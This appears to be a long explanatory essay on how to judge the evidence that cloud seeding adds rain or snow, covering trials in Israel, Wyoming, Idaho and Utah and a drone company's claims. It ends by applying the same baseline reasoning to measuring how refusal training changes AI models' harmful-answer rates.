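The planners had estimated from past rainfall that about 300 units would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many units, and they expected only 35 to 40 a year.

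| True increase | Units needed | Years at 35 to 40 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | about 8 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 30 to 34 |
| 5% | 4,800 | 120 to 137 |
| 1.8% | about 37,000 | about 1,000 |

The trial was somewhat more precise than this. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, was about 7 percentage points, so with only 206 units it had slightly more than a four in five chance of detecting a 20 per cent effect. The chance was about two in five for a 10 per cent effect and one in six for a 5 per cent effect. Even at this precision, a proper test of a 10 per cent effect would take over twenty winters, because suitable weather came less often than expected and the trial averaged only 29 units a year.

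Israel 4 is good evidence against a gain of 20 per cent but provides little evidence either way about a gain of 5 per cent. The 13 per cent gain from Israel 2, the basis for the whole operational programme, lies inside Israel 4's confidence interval, so the trial did not rule it out. But if seeding had really been adding 13 per cent, the trial would have produced an estimate of 1.8 per cent or lower only about 7 times in 100.

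Seeding could also have an effect on days that the trial left out. Benjamini and colleagues note that recent studies of the insides of clouds find seeding most effective where natural rain formation is inefficient. In the 1970s Gagin and Neumann believed the opposite, that the effect grew with natural rainfall. Days with little forecast rain may well include many inefficient clouds, but Israel 4 excluded them because even a large percentage increase in very little rain would not have paid for the flight. A trial designed only to test whether silver iodide can make rain might have excluded the wettest days instead.

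Seeding is also limited by how many clouds an aircraft can reach. As it flies up and down its line, clouds drift past the parts it has left. Benjamini and colleagues say that even with the best current practice, an aircraft reaches only a small fraction of the clouds it might have seeded. A strong effect on each treated cloud could therefore shrink to a percent or two over the basin.

### The decision to stop

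The Water Authority announced in early 2021 that it would stop seeding. Israel National News reported that the authority put the extra 1.8 per cent at only five million cubic metres of water a year, and that its economists had found that the water was worth less than the seeding cost. Ending the programme would save over 3 million shekels a year.

That works out at about 60 agorot, or 0.6 shekels, per cubic metre. During the operational years, Israel National News' *Seeding the clouds* had reported a 13 per cent increase in rain and 60 million extra cubic metres a year, at 10 agorot each. Scaling the authority's later figures up to a 13 per cent effect gives about 36 million cubic metres at 8 agorot each, close to the old price. The same seeding was therefore a bargain at the effect Israel 2 reported but a waste of money at the effect Israel 4 estimated.

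The authority used the best available estimate of seeding's effect to value the extra water, then compared that value with the cost of seeding. It could decide to stop without proof that seeding was useless. This is a more sensible use of a null result than treating "not significant" as zero, though with an interval this wide the economists could have been wrong by a large factor.

A second reason for the halt was that the lake was nearly full after two rainy winters. Globes' *Cloud seeding halted as Kinneret rises* (2021) gave the high water level as the main explanation. That reason no longer applies. Ashkenazi (2026), in *Israel's natural water reserves hit 100-year low after two years of drought*, reports that the lake's available water over the two seasons to April 2026 came to about 208 million cubic metres, the lowest in a century of measurements. At the trial's estimate of a 1.8 per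 cent increase, seeding through both winters would have added at most 10 million cubic metres, and probably less, because the same percentage increase yields less water in a dry winter than in an average one.

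## Operational seeding judged against past years

Few paying customers will agree to leave half of their storms unseeded. Israel did so in 2013, after 38 years of seeding without randomization. Most programmes never do, so their evaluators look for a counterfactual baseline in the years before seeding began. North American Weather Consultants (2022) explains that, under rules that took effect in 2012, anyone who seeds winter clouds from the ground in Colorado must include a comparison of this kind, between the target and a control, in every annual report. The company has seeded clouds in the western United States for decades and does many of these evaluations itself.

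### A line through the unseeded winters

The evaluator picks a control area near the target, but out of reach of the silver iodide, and collects precipitation records for both from winters before the seeding. Plotting one against the other gives a cloud of points, and the evaluator fits a straight line through it (a regression):

P = a + b × C

Here C is a winter's precipitation in the control area, P is the predicted precipitation in the target, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the unseeded winters. For each seeded winter, the evaluator puts the measured C into the formula and compares the prediction with T, the precipitation that the target actually got. Over all the seeded winters,

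effect = (sum of T ÷ sum of P) − 1

Suppose the unseeded winters give a = 50 mm and b = 1.2, and three seeded winters follow:

| Seeded winter | Control, C (mm) | Predicted target, P (mm) | Measured target, T (mm) | T ÷ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 290 | 330 | 1.14 |
| Second | 300 | 410 | 400 | 0.98 |
| Third | 400 | 530 | 623 | 1.18 |
| Total | 900 | 1,230 | 1,353 | 1.10 |

The evaluator would report that seeding increased precipitation by 10 per cent.

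One strength of the method is that a total for the whole winter includes the storms that the operator skipped. Without them, an operator who seeds only the most promising storms can make useless seeding look good. Hsu and Changnon, in *Using Historical Data to Evaluate Two Large-Area Operational Seeding Projects*, favoured periods of a month or a season for this reason, although they accepted that the unseeded storms would dilute any effect and make it harder to detect.

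Using a control area can greatly change the estimated effect of seeding. Hsu and Changnon evaluated a summer programme in Kansas called Muddy Road. Most of the target had more rain in the seeded years, 1975 to 1979, than its average for 1931 to 1971, so seeding seemed to have increased rainfall. But once they adjusted for rain in the neighbouring counties, every estimate for the whole season was a decrease, of between 3 and 11 per cent, and none was statistically significant. The estimate for a programme in Oklahoma was a decrease of about 5 per cent, also not significant.

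### How the line moves

The calculation assumes that without seeding, the old relation between the two areas would have continued. Suppose that trees grow up around the control gauges in the example, so that they catch 8 per cent less snow than before. The control area really had more snow than the gauges recorded, and the line should have predicted more for the target. With that correction, the effect falls from 10 per cent to 2. A change in the usual direction of storms would do similar damage, as would warming that turns snow to rain in one area before the other. (Comparing a new AI model with last year's has the same weakness, because much besides the safety measures has usually changed.)

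In Israel, the ratio of inland to coastal rain varies even without seeding. Levin and colleagues divided the rain from 1949 to 2007 into blocks, each containing as much coastal rain as the unseeded days of Israel 2, and calculated the ratio for each block. On unseeded days, the ratio for the eastern Upper Galilee ranged from 1.15 to 1.33. The highest value is 16 per cent above the lowest, a bigger difference than the 13 per cent gain attributed to seeding in Israel 2.

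Drift of this kind also distorts p values. The usual test treats the seeded years as a random sample of the whole record, but they are consecutive, and many changes in the weather also last for several years. Ruben Gabriel and D. Petrondas studied the problem in 1983. According to Hsu and Changnon, simulations by them and others showed that the true significance level could be up to twice the nominal one. An evaluator who announces success whenever p is below 0.05 could then be wrong about useless seeding 10 per cent of the time instead of 5. Hsu and Changnon propose halving the threshold to 0.025.

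This correction is milder than one might expect. A result with a p value of 0.001 would easily remain significant after it, but some popular results would not. Hsu and Changnon describe a 39 per cent fall in hail losses in the eastern part of Muddy Road as significant at the 6 per cent level, which misses their own stricter threshold by a wide margin.

The factor of two also makes no allowance for an evaluator who chooses the gauges after the rain has fallen. In 2013 Santa Barbara County in California asked North American Weather Consultants whether it was possible to evaluate the county's seeding programme, which had run for years without an evaluation. *Target/Control Analyses for Santa Barbara County's Operational Winter Cloud Seeding Program* describes how the company searched for gauges with long records, checked their quality, and settled on three control sites and four target sites.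 There is no sign of bad faith in this, but if ten gauges could have served as controls, there would have been 120 ways to choose three, and readers would need to know how much the result varied across those choices.

The seeded years may not be a fair sample either. Hsu, Gabriel and Changnon list "starting and stopping effects" among the main problems of evaluation. Sponsors tend to start seeding after a drought and suspend it when there is too much snow. If the target had been unusually dry compared with its neighbours, it would probably recover somewhat in the following years anyway, and the regression estimate would include that recovery as an effect of seeding.

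### Israel's 38 years without a draw

Technical trouble sometimes interrupted Israel's operational seeding, and analysts used these unplanned gaps as controls. Technical trouble has little to do with the weather, so such days make a better control than days the operator thought unpromising. Benjamini and colleagues summarise the results as a gain of 6 to 11 per cent in the years up to 1990 and no gain by 2002.

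The gaps in operational seeding provided little unseeded rain for comparison because aircraft seeded most rainy days. During this period, it took one to two decades to accumulate as much unseeded coastal rain as Israel 2 had used for its comparison, up from about three years before the experiments began.

Levin and colleagues therefore included unseeded days going back to 1949. They kept only days when at least three-quarters of the gauges recorded rain, which left 1,088 seeded and 1,301 unseeded days. The double ratio was 1.00. In Israel 2, deep low-pressure systems had brought a larger share of the rain on seeded days than on unseeded days, which helped to explain the apparent gain. Over the longer period, this difference shrank from 13 percentage points to 3, and the apparent gain disappeared.

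But this is itself a historical comparison, and Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati argued that unseeded days from decades ago were no longer a valid baseline. Givati and Rosenfeld had proposed that air pollution was reducing rain over the hills downwind of the coastal cities, because polluted clouds contain many small droplets, which are slow to merge into raindrops. If pollution was reducing rain while silver iodide was increasing it, a ratio of 1.00 could hide a real benefit. Rosenfeld had also objected to an earlier analysis by Kessler and colleagues for the water authorities, because most of its unseeded days came late in the season, when the hills naturally get a larger share of the rain.

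In *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi et al*, Levin, Halfon and Alpert answered that the ratio of inland to coastal rain had dropped below its old level within the first three years of operational seeding, too suddenly for a slow build-up of pollution to be the cause. They also thought it implausible that two opposite effects would cancel so neatly. An earlier paper by the same three scientists had traced the long decline in the ratio to increased rain at stations a little inland, probably caused by the growth of cities. When they used control stations right on the coast, they found no decline. The season didn't explain the result either, since about half of both the seeded and the unseeded days in their data fell before mid-January.

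The argument about stations is the strongest of these. If the decline depends on the choice of coastal gauges, it is poor evidence that pollution was reducing rainfall in the hills. The sudden drop is less convincing, because the ratio also varied widely between blocks of unseeded days, and a few low years could be chance. The two effects also don't have to cancel exactly, since a gain of a few per cent would be hard to distinguish from a ratio of 1.00 in records this variable.

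Kessler and colleagues had faced the same difficulty. Their regression showed some gain from operational seeding but their double ratio showed none, and they concluded that its effectiveness was "still not proven beyond doubt". Both sides in the dispute had to assume how rainfall would have changed over fifty years without seeding. The randomised Israel 4 trial did not require that assumption. It estimated a gain of 1.8 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

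### What Utah reports

Utah was about to expand its cloud seeding programme as Israel was ending its own. According to Deseret News' *Is cloud seeding the answer to Utah's water problems* (2026), the annual budget has grown from $350,000 to $7 million since 2022, with another $17 million in one-time funding. The Utah Division of Water Resources' *2026 Division Legislative Update* (2026) records that the state had 187 remotely controlled generators and three drone programmes by January 2026.

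Deseret News (2026) reports that the division estimates this programme adds at least 180,000 acre-feet of streamflow a year (about 220 million cubic metres), at $55 to $60 per acre-foot. It also reports that seeding can "likely" increase precipitation by 15 per cent. In FOX 13 News' *Utah now runs the world's largest remote-controlled cloud seeding program*, a state engineer puts the average increase in snowpack at 10.4 per cent, with no mention of what he compared it with.

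The published evaluations are mostly more modest. For central and southern Utah, Flanagan and Cammans (2023), in *Annual Cloud Seeding Report*, estimate a long-run gain of 11 per cent in winter precipitation, but only 4 per cent in the snowpack on 1 April. For two northern counties, North American Weather Consultants (2023) estimates a gain of 5 to 6 per cent in precipitation. The company estimates a gain of 3 to 6 per cent in snowpack for the western Uintas and 3 to 5 per cent for the High Uintas, where it warns that the exact effect is "particularly challenging" to determine. The company that did the seeding also produced all these figures, by comparing target and control areas.

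The central and southern programme, which began in the winter of 1974, has the longest history. Thompson and Griffith, in *Seven Years of Weather Modification in Central and Southern Utah*, fitted their lines to the winters from 1956 to 1973. Griffith, Thompson and Risch, in *A Winter Cloud Seeding Program in Utah*, reported a gain of about 11 per cent after 13 seeded winters. Griffith, Thompson and colleagues reported 14.6 per cent after 19 seeded winters, and North American Weather Consultants (2024) reported 12 per cent.

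Four decades of similar estimates aren't independent tests, because each new estimate includes the seeded winters of the one before, and few winters since 1973 have been unseeded and could be added to the baseline. If storms began dropping a slightly larger share of their precipitation on the target area in the mid-1970s, every later evaluation would show a gain even if seeding had no effect.

The 12 per cent figure is also much less certain than it looks. The company reports significance at the 0.06 level in a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results that favour seeding. This implies a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval from about a 3 per cent loss to a 27 per cent gain. In the worst case that Gabriel and Petrondas found, the true p value would be about 0.12. Yet a state study in 2018 put the extra streamflow from this programme at 83,654 acre-feet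 a year, which is far more precise than this uncertainty allows.

The estimated increases also differ, at 11 per cent for precipitation and 4 per cent for snowpack. If snow in the target area now melts earlier than snow in the control area, the April comparison will miss part of a real gain. Flanagan and Cammans prefer the precipitation figure because its results are "strongest mathematically". This is reasonable, but a close fit in the unseeded winters doesn't mean that the same line still applies fifty years later.

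The following year, Osborne and Yorty's *Annual Cloud Seeding Report* (2024) raised the figure for northern Utah to about 8 per cent. The rise must come from a different choice of winters, places or measurements, because the new figure covers only the seasons from 1989 to 2022 and so doesn't include a further winter of seeding. Osborne and Yorty left out the winter of 2023 because it was extremely wet and seeding had been suspended during it. That was reasonable, since a line fitted to ordinary winters may fail in an extreme one, but they made the decision after seeing what the winter was like.

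They also report that a new seeding programme now affects one of their main control sites. Extra snow there raises the prediction for the target, which makes the company's seeding look less effective.

### The federal auditors' view

GAO heard several of these complaints when it reviewed the field in 2024. One person it consulted warned that wetter and drier periods undermine the baseline in long studies, and another that controls are getting harder to find as seeding spreads. Others said that operators who evaluate themselves may benefit from a good result, for example through a contract extension. A researcher said that some operators may report only positive results to justify their programmes to sponsors.

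GAO also cites a 2022 review which found that people often quote gains of 5 to 15 per cent but rarely mention the statistical uncertainty. Osborne and Yorty's report uses the same range for past results in northern Utah. A study of North Dakota's programme from 1977 to 2018 found an average increase of 3 per cent over nine comparisons, but seven of the nine were inconclusive even at a lenient significance threshold of 0.10.

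State rules do little to make the evidence consistent. Colorado requires a periodic evaluation using different methods in addition to the annual one, while Idaho's annual reports need not assess effectiveness. GAO suggests that states could make proper evaluation a condition of a seeding licence, though it notes that the money and expertise may be lacking. GAO criticises how operators evaluate seeding, but it did not recalculate Utah's figures, so it does not establish whether Utah's gain is real.

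### When the old years are still useful

Historical comparisons are good at detecting large effects and large exaggerations. If a natural ratio can drift by 16 per cent, an estimated gain of 10 per cent is weak evidence by itself, but a true gain of 50 per cent should stand out. These comparisons are also inexpensive, and for programmes that have seeded every suitable storm for decades, they may be the only evidence about the past.

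They would be much more convincing if the evaluator named the gauges and the unseeded years before the seeding started, and published the result for every plausible control area. It's too late to do this for Utah's past winters, but the state could do it for the next ten. A range is also more useful to a sponsor than a single percentage. Silverman emphasised confidence limits for this reason in *On the Use of Ratio Statistics*, his evaluation of the Kings River programme from 1955 to 2004.

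A paid seeding programme can also include some randomisation. Gabriel and Changnon, in *Piggyback Weather Experimentation*, proposed seeding every suitable storm but letting chance decide the dose, the material or the place of release. Farmers would get all the seeding they had paid for, and scientists would get a fair comparison between treatments, though not between seeding and no seeding. If a double dose brought no more snow than a single one, either silver iodide does nothing or the single dose was already enough.

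Utah could now run a stricter test fairly cheaply. Its operators can switch generators on and off remotely, so a random schedule could leave half of them idle in each storm, much as the Oman trial did with its charged wires. The state is instead running a project called SNOWSCAPE, in which researchers used mobile radars, weather balloons and gauges to gather data from 11 storms between January and March 2026. Utah Division of Water Resources' *SNOWSCAPE 2026* explains that the usual snow stations capture "only a small fraction of mountain conditions". The researchers will use the storm data to calibrate computer models, then simulate three winters of seeding to estimate how much snow and streamflow it adds.

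## Wyoming and Idaho: simulated storms and radar tracks as the baseline

Utah's plan to simulate three winters of seeding has a precedent in Wyoming, where scientists evaluated one programme with both a randomised trial and a weather model. In the trial, seeding added an estimated 3 per cent to snowfall, which was not statistically significant. The project's scientists nevertheless announced a gain of 5 to 15 per cent in December 2014, and water managers across the West adopted that figure. A fuller set of model runs later showed a gain of 5 per cent in seeded storms, or about 1.5 per cent of a year's precipitation.

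### The trial in Wyoming

Wyoming spent about $14 million on the project and had different organisations do the seeding and the evaluation, which Utah's programmes mostly have not done. According to the Wyoming Water Development Commission's *Wyoming Weather Modification Program*, Weather Modification Inc. did the seeding and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) evaluated it.

The randomised part ran for six winters from 2008 in the Medicine Bow and Sierra Madre ranges, which often get the same storms. The staff declared a case when the air near the mountain tops was colder than −8 °C, the wind would carry silver iodide into the clouds, and there was supercooled water for it to freeze. One range, chosen at random, was then seeded for four hours, and the other served as the control. This is the crossover design of Israel 1, with shorter cases and an adjustment for snowfall at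 gauges that the seeding was unlikely to reach. The team specified the calculation before the trial began.

Only 118 of the project's 154 cases counted, according to its draft summary, which Busto and Kowalski (2015) passed on to Colorado's water board in *Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program*. Gauge readings failed the quality checks in 23 cases, and too few burners were working in the other 13. The people who checked the gauges did not know which range the draw had picked, so they could not favour either result.

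In the 118 cases, snowfall with seeding was 1.03 times the estimated natural snowfall (p = 0.28). The draft summary and High Country News wrongly described the p value as a 28 per cent probability that the increase was due to chance.

The result still limits how large the effect could be. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 8 per cent if the test was two-sided and 13 per cent if it was one-sided. The result is therefore consistent with no gain or a gain of 5 per cent, but not with a gain of 15 per cent.

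The planners expected 65 to 70 cases a winter, enough to detect a gain of 15 per cent and possibly 10, but got about 26. *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation* (Geerts and Rauber, 2022) says that 118 cases would still have been enough if seeding had added 15 to 20 per cent, but that detecting the much smaller effect that appeared would have taken over 1,000. At about 20 usable cases a winter, collecting that many would take about 50 years.

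### How 3 per cent became 5 to 15

Roy Rasmussen, who led the NCAR evaluation, told Snider (2014) that silver iodide released over the western range had sometimes drifted onto the eastern one. When that happened, both ranges got extra snow and the difference between them was zero. "So when we eliminated those cases, we started seeing the signal pop out," he said. The team also analyzed the cases with the most seeding separately and ran a weather model for three of the six winters.

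| Analysis | Cases | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-specified | 118 | 3% |
| Leaving out cases where ground instruments found drifting silver iodide | 21 removed | 4% |
| Leaving out cases where the model showed it affecting snowfall | 18 removed | 9% |
| Only cases with at least 27 burner-hours, out of a possible 32 | 62 kept | 17% |
| Weather model, three winters | – | 10 to 15% |

The scientists called their final range of 5 to 15 per cent an "accumulation of evidence" from all of this.

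There are decent reasons to remove the contaminated cases. Outside reviewers had warned about drift before the trial, and instruments near the Medicine Bow gauges confirmed it. A contaminated control makes a real effect look smaller, as it probably did in the Colorado Pilot Project. A larger dose should also have a larger effect, and the first Snowy Mountains trial in Australia had shown a similar pattern.

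But contamination can't explain most of the jump from 3 to 9 per cent. Suppose that the 18 contaminated cases showed no difference between the ranges, as Rasmussen described, and that the other 100 showed a gain of 9 per cent. The full set should then have shown about 7.6 per cent. If the draw split the cases evenly, getting down to 3 per cent would require seeding over the Sierra Madre to have added roughly 40 per cent to snowfall on the next range. (This treats all cases as equally snowy, so it is only approximate.)

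A more likely explanation for part of the rise is that removing these cases unbalanced the comparison. In all 18, the draw had made the Sierra Madre the target. If they shared a kind of weather that naturally favours the Medicine Bow, removing them makes the unseeded Medicine Bow look drier, while the same weather stays in the data for the days when the Medicine Bow was the target. The Israel 4 statisticians refused to drop a single failed day for a similar reason. It would have been fairer to use the model to identify that kind of weather in both groups of cases and remove all of it.

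The 17 per cent figure has a similar problem. If 62 well-seeded cases averaged a gain of 17 per cent and all 118 averaged 3, the 56 lightly seeded cases must have averaged a loss of more than 10 per cent. A weak dose might have no effect, but nobody proposed that it would reduce snowfall that much. The number of burners in use also depended on the wind direction, which affects how natural snow is distributed across the two mountain ranges. As with the warm storms at Climax, the best-looking subgroup may have benefited from favourable weather rather than from seeding.

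Aircraft measurements added little. University of Wyoming researchers first estimated gains of up to 25 per cent in seven light storms, but they knew which clouds contained silver iodide, and further flights did not repeat the result.

The project's scientists acknowledged most of this. They wrote that they had analysed the data in several ways to reach a positive result and so could not claim statistical significance. They still thought the main analysis would probably have shown a gain if the design had allowed for drift and weak doses. That hypothesis was worth testing in another trial, and the Australians ran one. The Wyoming Water Development Commission instead cites the 5 to 15 per cent finding as the basis for moving a project from research to operational seeding.

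### Running the same storm twice

A weather model divides the air over the mountains into boxes and calculates, step by step, how wind, heat and moisture move between them. NCAR scientists added a module that simulates how silver iodide particles travel from the burners into the cloud and freeze droplets, and how the resulting ice crystals grow and fall as snow. A real storm can be observed only with the burners on or with them off, but the scientists could simulate the same storm both ways and subtract the unseeded snowfall from the seeded snowfall.

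The draft summary's 10 to 15 per cent came from this method, although the model got the timing of the supercooled water wrong in about a third of cases. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) later covered all six years with an ensemble, a set of many runs that differ in their starting conditions and in their formulas for processes too small to simulate directly. The average gain in seeded storms was 5 per cent, the bottom of the range that Wyoming had announced, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 3 and 7 per cent.

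This is a reasonable best estimate, and it matches the 3 per cent from the gauges fairly well. But the gauge data are almost as consistent with no effect, and the model was very unlikely to produce that result. It assumes that silver iodide freezes supercooled droplets, so simulated seeding will usually add snow if the particles reach such droplets. The forecast in Israel 4 avoided this problem by leaving silver iodide out. The Wyoming runs estimate how much snow seeding adds if the module is right, but they can't test whether it is.

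The amount depends above all on supercooled water. Geerts and Rauber describe it as one of the hardest quantities for a model to predict, and say the available formulas disagree widely. Scientists check models mostly against precipitation, which gauges measure in many places, and rarely against supercooled water. A model can therefore produce the right natural snowfall but leave too much supercooled water, which would exaggerate the effect of seeding. The model must also simulate the natural ice and the path of the silver iodide correctly. If every run shares an error in any of these, the average will be wrong and the spread between runs will not reveal it.

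### From a storm to a year

Seeding can only add snow when there is something to seed. In the Medicine Bow and Sierra Madre, about 30 per cent of precipitation came from clouds that met the trial's criteria. The gain over a year is therefore

0.30 × 5% = 1.5%

or about 1 per cent using the gauge result. In a place that gets 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, 300 mm would come from seedable clouds, and seeding all of them would add 15 mm. The draft summary gives the 30 per cent as a share of winter precipitation only, in which case the gain over a full year is smaller still.

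Terry Deshler, an atmospheric scientist on the project's advisory committee, made this point when the results came out. KOWB's *Cloud-Seeding Research Aided By University Of Wyoming Scientists* reports that he converted the 5 to 15 per cent figure into 1.5 to 5 per cent of the snowpack. The smaller figure was not repeated as widely as the larger one. Mike Madden, a state legislator on the water committee, commented under Snider's article that he had known the number "would morph into something other than what the research showed". High Country News reported that cities and water districts in the Colorado River basin had used the larger figure to justify continuing or expanding their seeding, while the federal Bureau of Reclamation wrote that proof was "still not in hand".

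Whether the water is worth buying also depends on the size of the effect. In one of the draft summary's examples, seeding adds 10 per cent to snowfall from seedable storms over 60 per cent of the high ground in the North Platte basin. This yields 7,100 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), or 1.8 per cent more streamflow, at about $53 per acre-foot. If seeding adds 5 per cent, as in the later ensemble estimate, the price doubles to about $107. Limited amounts of water from two reservoirs on the same river were selling at $30 and $75.

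### Lines on the radar

In January 2017 scientists in Idaho tried to see the effect of seeding directly. In their project, SNOWIE, aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, releasing silver iodide along tracks about 50 kilometres long. If seeding worked, snow should appear downwind in long narrow lines that matched the tracks and drifted with the wind. Such lines rarely form naturally, so the cloud on either side could serve as the baseline.

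The lines appeared on radar, and French, Friedrich and colleagues (2018) followed the process from the first ice crystals through their growth to snow falling out of the cloud. The Swiss drone flights established the first step, and SNOWIE established the rest.

Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, then estimated how much snow fell. They removed by hand every radar echo that didn't belong to a seeding line, and converted the remaining echoes into snowfall with a formula of the form

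Z = a × Sᵇ

where Z is the strength of the echo, S is the snowfall rate, and a and b depend on the kind of snowflake. Nobody knew the right values exactly, so the team picked the pair that best matched the gauges each day and tried hundreds of others to get a range.

| Date (2017) | Minutes of seeding | Natural snow nearby | Water from seeding (acre-feet) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
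| 19 January | 20 | light | 100 | 64 to 157 |
| 20 January | 86 | almost none | 196 | 146 to 354 |
| 31 January | 24 | light | 275 | 152 to 389 |

Spread over the area where it fell, the snow on each day would melt to between 0.05 and 0.14 mm of water.

The most convincing case is 20 January, when the gauge at Silver Creek recorded no snow before the lines arrived, 0.28 mm while they passed, and none afterwards. On 31 January, one of two side-by-side gauges at the same site showed an increase of 0.25 mm as the lines passed, and the other showed no noticeable change. Friedrich and colleagues trusted the first because the radar clearly showed the lines overhead. They also acknowledged that the seeded clouds might have produced some snow without seeding, though the natural clouds nearby gave weaker echoes.

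### Why three good cases don't make a season

SNOWIE showed that seeding winter clouds over mountains with silver iodide can put snow on the ground, settling a point that some people had doubted. But the same features that made these three cases so clear make them a poor guide to how much snow seeding adds over a winter.

SNOWIE seeded clouds on 18 occasions. Geerts and Rauber call the three published cases "low-hanging fruit" because they had so little natural snow to hide the lines of seeded snow. Those three cases average 190 acre-feet. If seeding produced nothing on the other 15 occasions, the average over all 18 would be 32 acre-feet. But seeding might equally have produced more on some of those occasions than in the published cases, since a cloud that is already snowing can also hold plenty of supercooled water. This is hard to determine by radar, which can't separate seeded snow from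 natural snow.

Much of a winter's snowpack comes from days when it would have snowed heavily anyway, and on those days the seeding lines on radar can't be distinguished from natural snowfall. A percentage increase calculated from the clear cases would also be meaningless, because natural snowfall on 20 January was close to zero.

Geerts and Rauber, who both worked on SNOWIE, write that no study, statistical or physical, has firmly measured the full effect of seeding for a single event or a season. They also object to the common claim of a 5 to 15 per cent increase because people rarely say whether it refers to one storm, all seeded storms or a whole winter. Idaho Power, the electricity company that paid for the SNOWIE seeding aircraft, puts the average increase from its own seeding at about 10 per cent, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?*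 (2026).

They prefer to improve the models with more measurements like SNOWIE's and then simulate whole seasons. They discourage new randomised trials because these usually need too many cases to be affordable, and experience in Wyoming and Israel supports that concern. But a model tuned on the clouds where seeding's effects are easiest to see still needs to be checked on other clouds, and a randomised trial with gauges is the best way to do that.

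### Rainmaker in Alaska

Rainmaker, a company founded in 2023 that seeds clouds from drones, now uses the SNOWIE method to prove its results to customers. In August 2026 it seeded clouds over the Kenai Peninsula in Alaska for about three hours, using 19 flares and about 374 grams of silver iodide. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) identifies seven seeding signatures on a government weather radar and estimates that they produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of "net new precipitation", with a mean of 57.6. Rainmaker's announcement described this as over 19 million gallons of water, "distinct from natural precipitation".

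The amount is not outlandish, given that the SNOWIE aircraft produced 100 to 275 acre-feet. Rainmaker also has sensible rules for deciding which echoes to count. According to its *Research Report*, the company considers when each echo appeared, how close it was to the release, the wind direction, and how the echo developed. KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* reports that the drones fly in distinctive patterns to make the signatures easier to recognise, and that by April the company had counted 82 signatures it called unambiguous.

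The Alaskan claim has a weak baseline because it was already raining. A Rainmaker representative told OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) that in a cloud that isn't precipitating, the radar signal starts low and rises once the seeding takes effect. In Alaska, Rainmaker itself reported that the signatures appeared within "weakening, yet ongoing" natural precipitation, and that conditions depended mainly on how much natural ice was present. Its instruments found supercooled water only intermittently, and the cloud tops were already ice. Natural showers could therefore have strengthened near the drones without seeding.

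Graham (2026), in *A California cloud-seeding company created rain near Homer — and an uproar*, puts the claimed rain at about 0.01 inches (roughly 0.25 mm) if spread over 100 square miles. Natural rainfall over the western peninsula during the seeding was under 5 mm. If it came to 2 mm in the area of the signatures, misjudging it by about 14 per cent would create or erase the whole effect. The real signatures may have covered less ground with heavier rain, which would make them easier to distinguish.

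The range of 45 to 65 acre-feet probably doesn't include this kind of error. Rainmaker says it used an ensemble similar to that of Friedrich and colleagues, who assumed that seeding had caused the radar echoes. Their range covered only the uncertainty in converting those echoes to snowfall. Rainmaker's range is also interquartile, so half of the company's own estimates fall outside it.

Katja Friedrich, who led the 2020 SNOWIE analysis, told National Geographic that she sees promise in seeding from drones but is sceptical of Rainmaker's published numbers. She worries that "cloud seeding is being oversold because we have a water crisis", and said that SNOWIE itself produced less snow than the team had hoped. Even by Rainmaker's figures, the volumes are small so far. DroneXL (2026) calculates that the 143 million gallons the company claims from its operations early in 2026 come to about 440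 acre-feet, while Utah credits its whole programme with as much as 200,000 acre-feet a year.

Rainmaker could test its method quite cheaply by having its drones carry dummy flares, with no silver iodide, on randomly chosen flights. Analysts who didn't know which flights were which would then search the radar for signatures. If they found almost none behind the dummy flares, the claim of net new rain would be much stronger. If they found signatures nearly as often behind the dummy flares as behind the real ones, most of the 57.6 acre-feet would have fallen anyway.

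## Refusal training compared with the model before it

AI developers can easily send the same dangerous request to a model with refusal training and to one without it, whereas Rainmaker can't observe the same cloud both seeded and unseeded. Choosing the model without refusal training is harder. The base model seems like the natural control, and researchers commonly assumed that it would hardly refuse at all.

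In 2024, *Base LLMs refuse too* tested that assumption on three small models with 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests and the assistant versions refused 90 per cent. Both refused 3 per cent of harmless requests.

Training therefore raised the refusal rate by 42 percentage points. The base models failed to refuse 52 requests in 100 and the assistants 10, so training cut these failures by about four fifths (42 ÷ 52 = 0.81). If the assistants refused everything that the base models had refused, training accounts for only 42 of their 90 refusals, and the other 48 would have happened anyway. Counting all 90 would credit training with about twice its real effect.

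### Newer models

Refusal rates vary widely among more recent base models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model refused 97.5 per cent of 200 plain harmful requests, a LLaMA base model 47.5 per cent and a Ministral base model 29.5 per cent. All three refused more after further training, but Qwen's rate could have risen by at most 2.5 points, compared with 70.5 for Ministral.

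In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) counted harmful answers instead of refusals. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The developers trained the base model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally to produce answers that score higher (reinforcement learning). An AI judge marked each answer to two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, as safe or unsafe. A different judge, which comes with SORRY-Bench, marked whether the answer fulfilled the request.

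| Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| After preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Finished assistant | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

From the base model to the finished assistant, harmful answers fell by 90 per cent in the first column, 72 per cent in the second and 56 per cent in the third. The training is the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the requests and the judge. Nearly all of the improvement came in the supervised stage. The later changes on SORRY-Bench mean little, because a second run of the fine-tuned model gave 3.9 per cent instead of 3.0. The rise on AILuminate from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent is too big to dismiss as run-to-run variation.

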